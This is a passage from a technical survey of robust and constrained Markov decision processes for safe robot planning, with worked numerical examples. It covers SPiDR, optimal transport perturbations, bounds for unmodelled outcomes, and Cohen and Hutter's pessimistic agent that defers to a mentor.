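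Data become more informative when the same unknown quantity affects many transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for that position and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. The method computes a separate confidence interval for each probability, then keeps only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that put every probability inside its interval.

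An example with one parameter shows why this helps. Suppose one action succeeds with probability θ and another with probability 1 − θ, and the data put each probability between 0.4 and 0.7. Neither can exceed 0.6, because the other would then be below 0.4. Separate intervals still allow both probabilities to be 0.7, or both to be 0.4, even though they must sum to 1.

Shared parameters make the set non-rectangular, so planning with it exactly is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in rectangular sets instead. The most practical of these again uses one interval per probability, but narrows each interval using information from the data about the shared parameters. The table gives results from 100,000 simulated runs at 99.9% confidence. Each range bounds the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model.

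| Benchmark | What the range measures | Separate intervals | Intervals narrowed through shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version | Probability of meeting the task specification | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, smallest version | Probability of meeting the task specification | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game, smallest version | Expected money | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

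The comparison is fair to the older method, which was already allowed to pool the counts of transitions with identical probabilities. For the rover, the older method guarantees nothing, while the new one guarantees nearly a 49% chance of success from the same data. The new method needed little extra computation, taking 115 seconds instead of 92.

The set is empty when no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, as when the data put both θ and 1 − θ between 0.6 and 0.7. If the parametric model is correct, this happens with probability at most α, so an empty set is evidence that the model is wrong. Separate intervals can't reveal this error because the observed frequencies always satisfy them. The test only checks the model against the environment that produced the data, so a model that fits the simulator perfectly will pass even if the real channels work differently.

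### Which outcomes Nature may produce

The list of possible outcomes can matter more than the radius. In the earlier example, adding a fall to the corridor's list cut its worst-case value from 5.64 to 0.64 and sent the robust planner to the ledge. A larger radius does little to reverse this. If Nature can move probability δ, the corridor is worth 5.94 − 106δ and the ledge 7.8 − 110δ, so the ledge stays ahead until δ reaches 0.465. For any δ between 0.018 and 0.465, the route depends only on whether the corridor's list includes a fall.

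A designer can make this choice without noticing, by choosing a distance. In a plain L1 set, Nature can move probability to any state in the model, including states the robot could not physically reach in one step. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* also considers sets based on the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, two other measures of how much distributions differ. Both are infinite if Nature gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the nominal model. If the simulator never produces a fall in the corridor, these sets exclude such falls at every radius. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* uses total variation, which is half the L1 distance, but imposes the same restriction explicitly by forbidding Nature to add new next states.

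Both defaults need scrutiny. A plain L1 set can make every place look about as dangerous as the ledge, which pushes the planner towards the route with the best nominal value. Restricting the set to the nominal outcomes makes the guarantee depend on whether the simulator's designers anticipated every possible outcome, a problem discussed in its own section below. Data help only partly. Petrik and Russell made their L1 sets less cautious by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. But a thousand corridor crossings without a fall show only that the chance of a fall per crossing is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

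The designer can put that figure directly into the set. Suppose Nature may move 0.05 of the probability in the corridor, with at most 0.003 of it going to falls. The worst case is then 0.94 × 6 − 0.003 × 100 = 5.34, and the planner takes the corridor. Separate limits for each outcome take more work to specify, but they let the designer guard against delays without assuming that falls are just as likely.

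### When the worst case is too cautious

Engineers often object that robust policies are too cautious to be useful. Crossing two ledges in a row shows how this can happen. With a 2% chance of falling at each ledge, the total risk is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If the uncertainty set allows the chance to rise to 7% at both ledges, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.93², or 13.51%. If it allows the rise at only one, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or 8.86%.

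These differences can determine whether the robot attempts the crossing. Suppose it receives 10 for crossing both ledges, −100 for falling and 0 for staying parked. Ignoring discounting, the expected return from crossing is 5.64 in the nominal model, 0.25 if Nature worsens one ledge and −4.86 if it worsens both. A planner that assumes both are worsened therefore keeps the robot parked.

Derman and colleagues identify two causes of excessive caution. One is rectangularity, which caused the same problem on the tilted floor. The other is that designers make uncertainty sets too large because good ones are hard to construct. In an experiment that illustrates the second cause, a simulated rover had to cross a grid, with a nominal 0.5% risk of failure at each step towards the goal. The robust agent trained against 15 failure probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1, and it learned never to reach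 the goal, even at the nominal risk. If the draws were uniform, the largest would be about 94% on average. Avoiding the goal is a sensible response to such a set, so the problem was the choice of set rather than worst-case planning.

One reply is to limit how often Nature may deviate from the nominal model. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) introduced this idea with a bound on the number of states whose parameters deviate. Grand-Clément describes a version in which Nature may deviate at most a fixed number of times along each trajectory. If Nature has k deviations left, the values satisfy

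$$v_k(s) = \max_a \min\Bigl\{ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[r + \gamma v_k(s')\bigr],\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[r + \gamma v_{k-1}(s')\bigr] \Bigr\},$$

where P̂ is the nominal kernel and r is the reward for the step. Nature either keeps to the nominal probabilities or uses up one deviation. When k is 0 only the first sum remains, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. The computation stays manageable because the planner only has to add the number k to the state. With k = 1, the robot in the example crosses the ledges.

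However, the best action may depend on k, so the robot needs a count of the deviations so far. Grand-Clément points out that a robot normally observes only the next state. After a safe crossing, it can't determine whether the chance of falling was 2% or 7%. Without a floor sensor or similar source of this information, the computed value may be higher than the robot can guarantee.

The limit also has to match the kind of shift. It suits local, independent faults, such as an oil spill at one ledge. A new floor polish would affect both ledges, so the true risk could be 13.51% while the planner's bound was 8.86%. Distribution shifts often have a common cause like this, so I expect a small limit to be hard to justify for most of them.

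Another approach is to update the set as the robot gathers experience. Derman and colleagues do this with URBE, a small tabular algorithm. After each episode, URBE recalculates the nominal probabilities from all the data so far and centres the set on them. The radius stays fixed, so the set moves towards the observed conditions without shrinking.

Recalculating the set takes too much computation in larger problems, so the deep-learning version keeps the set fixed. It adds a random exploration bonus that tends to be larger where the agent's value estimates are more uncertain. In the rover task, this agent earned a high reward at the nominal risk and lost less reward than ordinary agents as the risk rose. In the pole-balancing task, the pole length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 after the agents had converged. The agent with the bonus recovered, while the plain robust agent never returned to its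 best reward. Neither agent updated its set, so the gain came from exploration.

A robot that learns after deployment has to experience new conditions before it can adjust to them, and its first few falls may already cause serious damage. Exploration can add to the danger because the robot tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. Learning after deployment is most useful when conditions change gradually or when early mistakes do little harm.

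### Comparing with a policy already in use

Often a company already has a working policy and wants to know whether a new one is better. The usual robust test accepts the new policy only if its worst return over the set is higher than the old policy's best return. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is better under every kernel. In their example, both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy also earns 1 beforehand. The new policy is always better by 1, but the test rejects it because its worst return is −9 and the old policy's best return is +10, and it would also reject the old policy if that policy were compared with itself.

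They propose comparing the two policies under the same kernel. If π_B is the existing, or baseline, policy, the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \bigl[R(\pi, P) - R(\pi_B, P)\bigr].$$

This is regret measured against the baseline rather than the best possible policy. The planner can keep the baseline and score 0, so the solution is at least as good as the baseline under every kernel in the set. The solution may need to randomize between actions. If one action gains 1 under the first of two kernels and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse, only randomizing between them guarantees an expected improvement, and choosing each with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

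Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets. Petrik and colleagues therefore also give an approximation that treats the baseline's own transitions as known exactly, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. On a simulated website, averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline significantly more than the standard robust method did when data were scarce, while the policy optimized for the nominal model could be much worse than the baseline. In the energy-trading problem, averaged over five runs, the approximation gave the best result in most cases.

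The approximation is reasonable when the company has long records of the baseline's actions and their results. After a shift, those records reflect the old conditions, so the assumption of no error may be badly wrong. The exact version avoids this problem but still guarantees only that the new policy will do no worse than the old one. For example, if the old robot would fall from a wet ledge on one trip in ten, a new robot that falls just as often would still meet this guarantee.

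## Writing safety as a constraint

A robust planner that weighs harm against reward will accept more harm if the reward rises. At a radius of 0.05, the planner in the earlier example chooses the corridor over the ledge. Suppose the warehouse starts promising fast delivery and raises the reward for arriving by the ledge from 10 to 14. The ledge's worst case becomes 0.93 × 14 − 0.07 × 100, or 6.02, which beats the corridor's 5.64, so the robot takes the ledge even though the worst-case chance of a fall is still 7%. Raising the penalty for a fall from 100 to 106 would make the robot choose the corridor again, but the designer would have to redo this calculation whenever a reward changed.

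### A limit that holds for every kernel

A constrained MDP separates harm from reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost, C(π, P), within a budget d. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, use the robust version:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi, P) \le d.$$

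A robust constrained MDP selects the policy with the best worst-case return among those that stay within the safety budget under every transition kernel in the uncertainty set. If the set contains the real kernel, the chosen policy stays within budget however large the rewards are.

The cost can be the probability of an accident. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski's *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls a system p-safe if its probability of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most p, and computes an upper bound on the worst-case probability. Assigning a cost of 1 to a fall and 0 to everything else gives the same quantity, provided the designer does not discount the cost. With γ = 0.99, a fall after a hundred steps counts as 0.37, so a discounted budget of 0.05 would allow such falls on almost 14% of trips.

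A safety constraint could limit the probability of a fall to 0.05. A robot that always takes the ledge meets this limit in the nominal model, where the probability is 0.02, but not in the worst case, where it is 0.07. The corridor meets the limit because the model includes no falls there. The ledge would meet it only if the uncertainty set's radius were 0.03 or less, whether a delivery is worth 10 or 10,000.

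### Expected cost and peak cost

An expected-cost limit applies to the average over trips, so a safe trip can offset a risky one. If the robot chooses its route at random and takes the ledge five times in seven, its worst-case chance of a fall is 5/7 × 0.07, which is exactly 0.05. With the reward at 14, this is also the best policy the constraint allows. A designer who wants every crossing to meet the limit has to forbid any action whose worst-case risk exceeds it.

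The limit also applies to the sum of costs within a trip. Suppose the cost measures the force of each collision. A trip with ten light touches of force 1 has a total of 10 and a peak of 1, while a trip with one crash of force 8 has a total and peak of 8. A limit of 9 on the total would allow the crash but not the touches. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits the highest cost reached along a trajectory. A peak limit of 2 would rule out the crash but allow a thousand light touches, so a robot that wears out gradually may need both limits.

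In its strict form, a peak limit applies to every state the policy has any chance of reaching. The ledge then fails even in the nominal model, because a 2% chance of a fall is still a chance. The paper considers this form hard to evaluate and potentially too pessimistic, and it solves a softer one. For tasks that end, the softer peak value of a state under a fixed action is

$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\bigr\}.$$

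The paper notes that the two forms agree when outcomes are deterministic. They can differ greatly when outcomes are random. If a fall has a cost of 1, the formula gives the ledge a peak of 0.02 in the nominal model and 0.07 in the worst case, the same values as under the expected-cost limit. The formula's result can also be lower than the true average peak. Suppose a robot scrapes a shelf at a cost of 0.5 and then has an even chance of a crash with a cost of 1. The average peak is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.5. An engineer who needs to rule out a catastrophe completely should not assume that this constraint does so.

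The paper's training method performed well in simulation. On a cart-and-pole task, a policy trained with small random changes in gravity had a peak cost of zero when the changes were four times as large. On a running robot, where the cost was excess motor torque, the peak cost stayed below the limit of 0.1, but gravity varied less in that test than in training.

### When reward and cost have different worst kernels

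The kernel that is worst for reward may not be the worst for safety. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example that can be read as a robot that must sometimes stop to cool its motors. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step of work. It can ask for a one-step pause, which a dispatcher grants with a probability somewhere between 25% and 75%. Reward is lowest at 75%, because the robot loses the most work, but cooling is worst at 25%, because it gets the fewest pauses, so no single probability produces both worst cases.

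The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which maximizes return minus λ times cost and adjusts λ until the policy meets the limit. With one known kernel, return and cost combine into a single reward that dynamic programming can maximize. With an uncertainty set, the worst kernel for return may differ from the worst kernel for cost, so the robust Bellman equation no longer applies to the combined reward. Using one worst kernel for that reward would make the result too optimistic, since one kernel cannot lower return and raise cost as much as two separately chosen kernels can.

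The cooling robot shows what goes wrong. Take γ = 0.5 and require a discounted total of at least 0.1 pauses. (Ma and colleagues require 1, which no policy in the example can reach, but their formulas also cover 0.1.)

| How often the robot asks to pause | Worst-case return | Worst-case pauses | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 | No |
| 42% of working steps | 1.73 | 0.10 | Yes |
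| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 | Yes |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement, but it does not maximize the Lagrangian for any value of the multiplier. Below a certain value, never pausing is best, and above it, always pausing is best. The Lagrangian's optimal value is 1.75 and the middle policy achieves 1.73, a difference called the duality gap. Choosing randomly between the two extreme policies before deployment could close this gap, but the warehouse would then have a 55% chance of getting a robot that never cools its motors.

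*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) describes the same obstacle for long-run average cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses another two-state example to show that limits on peak cost can produce a gap even with only one kernel.

Several newer methods avoid the sum by optimizing one term at a time. The method in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the worst-case cost while the policy is over budget and improves the return otherwise. Ma and colleagues use a similar method, which learned the longer, safer path across a slippery grid, while its non-robust counterpart took the short one.

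The guarantees for these methods need careful reading. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) reported the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum now withdraws that result and states that the problem is NP-hard even for state-action rectangular sets. Ganguly and colleagues claim that their method is guaranteed to work quickly, which is hard to reconcile with NP-hardness unless their assumptions exclude the hard cases. The theorem of Ma and colleagues leaves an error that remains however long training continues. This error grows with the size of the uncertainty set and affects both the return and the safety limit.

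Checking a finished policy avoids these difficulties. For a rectangular set and a problem that fits in a table, the designer can treat cost as the only objective, compute the policy's worst-case cost exactly, and reject the policy if that cost exceeds the budget. A poor policy search then lowers return but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

### SPiDR

This exact check is not available for a neural network that controls a walking robot. Engineers usually use domain randomization instead and require the average cost over the simulators to stay within budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In its example, an action leads to a costly state with probability 0.5 + ε in every simulator and 0.5 + 2ε in the real world. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 55%, the action passes in every simulator but fails in reality, where the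 probability is 60%. Drawing more simulators would not remove this shared error.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters, such as mass or motor strength.
2. Run the policy in each simulator.
3. At every step, give the current state and action to n further simulators and record the next state that each one predicts.
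4. Compute the variance of these predictions for each coordinate of the state, and add the variances to get v(s, a).
5. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ sets the degree of caution.
6. Train the policy with any standard constrained method, keeping the average of the new cost within the original budget.

Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will drift sideways by 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres when it turns slowly, and by 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres when it turns fast. The predictions are spread ten times as widely at high speed, so the penalty is a hundred times as large. The policy learns to turn slowly unless the larger penalty fits within the budget.

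The guarantee starts from a bound on the real cost. Let P* be the real kernel and P_ξ a simulator with parameters ξ. Then

$$C(\pi, P^{*}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[C(\pi, P_{\xi})\bigr] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_W(P_{\xi}, P^{*})\bigr].$$

D_W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L limits how sharply future cost can change between neighbouring states. If the penalty at every state and action is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest D_W for any simulator, a policy that stays within the budget in training also does so in the real world.

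Nobody can compute that penalty without real data, so SPiDR uses λv instead. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a multiple of v plus remainder terms bounds the distance. They assume that the state space is bounded, that the simulators' predictions never collapse to a single point, and that both reality and each simulator lie within a fixed distance of the average simulator. One remainder term grows with that fixed distance and does not shrink as n increases. A large enough λ can cover this term, but simulation cannot show how large λ must be. The guarantee therefore depends on a judgement about the simulators, much like the choice of radius.

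The method did well on hardware. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, with a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint came too close to its limit. They ran five hardware trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

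SPiDR met the cost budget on both robots. Plain domain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. Domain randomization also often made the car overshoot the target, so SPiDR's slower driving earned more reward. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, whereas RAMU, another robust method, followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of trials. RAMU had trained on a single simulator without randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

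These samples are small, so even with ten successes in ten trials, that policy's failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The team also used the real robots to choose λ, starting with a large value and lowering it until the real cost was close to the budget. A cautious first value may well protect the first run, but the reported balance of safety and performance depended on real trials.

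A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget. On the race car, the real cost exceeded the limit even with a simulated budget of zero, because the training algorithm could not bring the simulated cost down to zero. A smaller budget also adds the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate.

### Optimal transport perturbations

The method of Queeney and colleagues needs only one training environment. The agent collects ordinary experience there, and two additional neural networks then alter the recorded next states, one to lower future reward and the other to raise future cost. The agent learns its value estimates from these altered states without needing to experience them. This gives reward and cost separate worst cases, as the robust constrained MDP requires.

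In the experiments, the alterations stretch or shrink the recorded movement by about 2% on average. If a cart moved 10 centimetres, the altered record would typically show 9.8 or 10.2. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the best such alterations give exactly the worst case over an uncertainty set based on optimal transport cost, which generalizes the Wasserstein distance. The trained networks only approximate these alterations, so the exact guarantee does not apply to the finished policy.

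Policies were tested on five simulated control tasks with altered physics. The table gives rewards relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which uses a safety constraint but no uncertainty set.

| Training method | Tests that met the safety limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 |
| Domain randomization over the parameter that changed in the test | 76% | 1.14 |
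| Domain randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| An adversary that takes over 10% of actions in training | 88% | 0.95 |

Domain randomization met the limit less often than the perturbations did, even though it trained on half of the test environments. When it varied the wrong parameter, it was hardly safer than standard training. The adversary was about as safe as the perturbations but earned less reward. It also caused more harm during training because its actions really took place.

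SPiDR suits a team with an adjustable simulator, while optimal transport perturbations suit a team that can collect data in only one environment. SPiDR penalizes disagreement even where it is harmless, such as uncertain drift in the middle of an empty hall, whereas the perturbations raise the estimated cost only if a changed movement could lead to harm.

However, the percentage changes in these experiments cannot add movement in a direction where none was recorded. If a robot drives straight along the ledge and its recorded sideways movement is zero, any percentage change leaves it at zero, so training never includes a sideways slip at that step. A different measure of transport cost could include one. SPiDR would penalize the slip only if its simulators predicted different sideways movements.

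## When the real environment lies outside the set

A certificate covers only the kernels in the uncertainty set. The real kernel can lie outside the set either because its probabilities differ from the nominal ones by slightly more than the radius allows, or because it produces an outcome the designer never listed. A general formula bounds the loss in the first case, but not in the second, because the planner has no figure for how bad the unlisted outcome can be.

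### A kernel slightly beyond the radius

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that some kernel P in the set is within total variation distance ε of the real kernel at every state and action, meaning that moving at most ε of probability turns one next-state distribution into the other. For a fixed policy, let D be the largest difference across states between its value under P and its value under the real kernel.

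This difference has two sources. At the next step, up to ε of probability lands in different states, which can change the remaining return by at most ε/(1 − γ). From then on the two values differ by at most D, by definition. Both effects come one step later, so discounting multiplies them by γ:

$$D \le \gamma\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + D\right), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

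The policy's real return is at least its robust value minus this margin. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, which leaves almost no guarantee.

Part of that margin is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the argument misplaces a fresh 1% of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track the probability on which the two kernels still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their margin is

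$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. They also prove that no smaller margin is always valid, using an example with two states. Read as a robot, it earns 1 per step forever in the model, but in reality it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. After 100 steps it still works with a probability of only 37%, and it loses half its discounted return. Small errors matter most in long tasks where the damage is permanent.

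*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the older bound by adding up the one-step errors along the path the agent actually follows. Errors in places the policy never reaches therefore do not affect the bound, so engineers should measure most carefully where the robot will drive. The paper cites Lobel and Parr for the view that better analysis of the gap cannot improve such bounds. This is true for very small errors, but at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, Lobel and Parr's analysis halves the margin.

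Once a tabular policy is finished, the designer can recompute its worst case at a larger radius instead of using the general formula. In the earlier example, if the designer underestimates the radius by 0.01, the worst case is 0.06 worse in the corridor and 1.1 worse on the ledge.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* bounds the gap between a deployed robust policy and the best policy for the real environment by the sum of two terms. The first is a sampling error, which shrinks with more simulation. The second measures how much the simulated disturbances differ from the real ones, and running more simulations does not change it.

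### An outcome that nobody listed

At a radius of 0.05, the robust planner certified a return of at least 5.64 for the corridor and rejected the ledge. Suppose that forklifts use the real corridor but are missing from the simulator. A forklift hits the robot on 10% of trips, all of which would otherwise have ended in an arrival, and each collision gives a return of −100. The corridor's real value is then 0.89 × 6 − 0.10 × 100 = −4.66. The ledge would have earned 7.8 if the simulator modeled it accurately, and 2.3 in the worst case within the uncertainty set. An ordinary planner would have taken the ledge, so robust planning made the result worse.

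A larger radius would not have produced a valid certificate. The worst outcome listed for the corridor is a late delivery, worth 0, so no radius can bring the corridor's computed value below 0. A collision chance of 0.3% is enough to break the certificate by pushing the corridor's return below 5.64.

Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence inherently have this limitation. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses one consequence in a proof, namely that any transition that is certain in the nominal model stays certain in every kernel at a finite divergence from it. For example, if a parked robot always stays safe in the simulator, it stays safe under every kernel in the set.

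Other sets include outcomes that do not occur in training, but an agent that learns by acting may lack the data to plan for them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) constructs problems with two states, two actions and a total variation set in which every learning algorithm fails. The worst kernel in the set leads to a state that the agent never reaches in the training environment, so it cannot learn what happens there. The paper calls this the curse of support shift. A simulator that can start from any state avoids the problem if its designers included that state.

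### The objection from unseen failures

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object to robust MDPs on similar grounds. They argue that the method assumes transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere, and that learning them requires exploration in which the agent would have to observe every failure the robust policy is supposed to avoid. They also doubt that an advanced agent can treat its environment as a fixed, finite MDP.

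The objection is too strong for sets built from counts of observed transitions, which can allow any transition among the listed states when data are missing. Engineers can also list a failure that has never happened, since they know, for example, that a robot driven off a ledge would fall.

Failures that nobody has thought of can lie outside the uncertainty set. Expanding the set to allow every transition from every state doesn't solve this, because the planner then has little reason to do anything. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. A cautious agent needs some way to find out which unfamiliar actions are safe, and Cohen and Hutter propose letting it ask.

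### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Their agent has no list of states. It has a countable collection of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on the entire history. One model might be "the floor grips well until December and badly afterwards", so a distribution shift can be one of the hypotheses. Each model starts with a positive prior weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it proceeds as follows:

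1. Rank the world-models by their current weight.
2. Keep the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models kept.
4. Either take that policy's next action or let a mentor choose the action.

Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three, and with β = 0.98 it keeps all four. Writing 𝓜ₜ for the models kept and V for the discounted return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy is

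$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

This is the robust objective with an uncertainty set that changes as evidence arrives.

The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current weights. It then computes X, the value of behaving like that mentor in that world, and defers if X exceeds its own worst-case value Y plus positive random noise, or if Y is 0. For example, if X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to 0.

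### The theorem on unprecedented events

Their main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. The designers need not know what E is or be able to describe it. Let w(μ) be the prior weight of the true world-model μ. Then the probability that the agent ever brings about E for the first time, through an action the mentor did not choose, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

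where c_E is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a second world-model, μ_E, which is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent cannot discard μ_E, because the weight of μ_E alone is more than the total weight the agent may discard. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent takes a better action if it has one and otherwise defers to the mentor. This can still fail if misleading observations shrink the weight of the true model so far that μ_E is discarded. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound.

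This addresses the forklift problem without requiring engineers to list forklifts, because the collection already contains a model in which the first trip down a busy corridor ends all reward. But the theorem has limits that are easy to miss.

The required β depends on the event. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 1% and μ_E has a hundredth of that, so c_E = 0.01. The bound is then 10,000 × (1 − β), and guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can take the first N actions, after which the true model may have a much larger weight. If its weight reaches 90%, a β of 0.99991 is enough. But c_E is still 0.01, because nothing that happened could distinguish the two models. The designer cannot know c_E for a failure that nobody can describe, and so cannot calculate a sufficient β.

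The guarantee is also harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance, because Cohen and Hutter define an event by the history so far and the current action, before its result is known. If E means "a forklift has hit the robot", the agent may enter the corridor and be hit. Every possible next action then counts as E, so the agent defers to the mentor and the theorem's condition still holds. To protect the robot, E has to mean something like "entering the corridor when the chance of a collision is at least 10%". The theorem covers such an event only if a program can recognize it within the time and memory limits that define the collection of models.

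### Whether the assumptions can hold

The theorem assumes that the true world-model is in the collection. Cohen and Hutter consider this harmless if the collection includes every computable model, which is reasonable because a forklift's behaviour is almost certainly computable. But if the collection is small enough to use, such as the models that one neural network can represent, the assumption is as doubtful as assuming that an uncertainty set contains the real kernel. If the true model is missing, Bayes' rule gives the most weight to the wrong models that predict best, and they may all be wrong about the corridor.

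Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the computation is impossible for a collection large enough to be safe. The approximate algorithm in their appendix examines every possible history up to a planning horizon, which is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. Even with two actions, two rewards and a single observation, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ histories, or about 10²⁷⁶. The algorithm also takes the minimum separately at each step, so the worst-case model can change from one step to the next, as in a rectangular set. The computed value can therefore be lower than the one in the definition.

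The guarantees also depend on a mentor who avoids the catastrophe, and they do not limit how often the agent asks for help before its questions become rare. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize comparing the agent with the mentor from the state the agent has already reached. Under that comparison, an agent that has wrecked itself matches the mentor perfectly, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path.

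Plaut and colleagues also replace the world-models with a measure of distance between states. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's actions, but it follows a prediction only if the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The key assumption, local generalization, is that the risk of copying the mentor's action from one state in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of limited complexity. Under these assumptions, the average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks both tend to 0, at rates the paper derives.

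The rates are slow when the state has many dimensions. With n dimensions and T steps, the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, a million steps would take about 100,000 questions with two dimensions and 530,000 with ten. The agent also detects only novelty that its distance measure captures. If the state does not record forklifts, the agent cannot tell a corridor busy with forklifts from an empty one.

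### Hypotheses that leave some things open

An agent can manage without a complete true model. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every action. A hypothesis is true if the environment's distribution is always in the set for the action taken. The distribution may change each time, even in response to the agent's past behaviour.

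One possible hypothesis is that the corridor leads to a delivery on at least 85% of trips. It does not specify whether the other trips end in a delay, a spill or a collision with a forklift. If the hypothesis is true and the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else, the average reward for using the corridor is at least 0.85.

For a hypothesis M, let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. Appel and Kosoy define the regret over T rounds as

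$$T \max_a f(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

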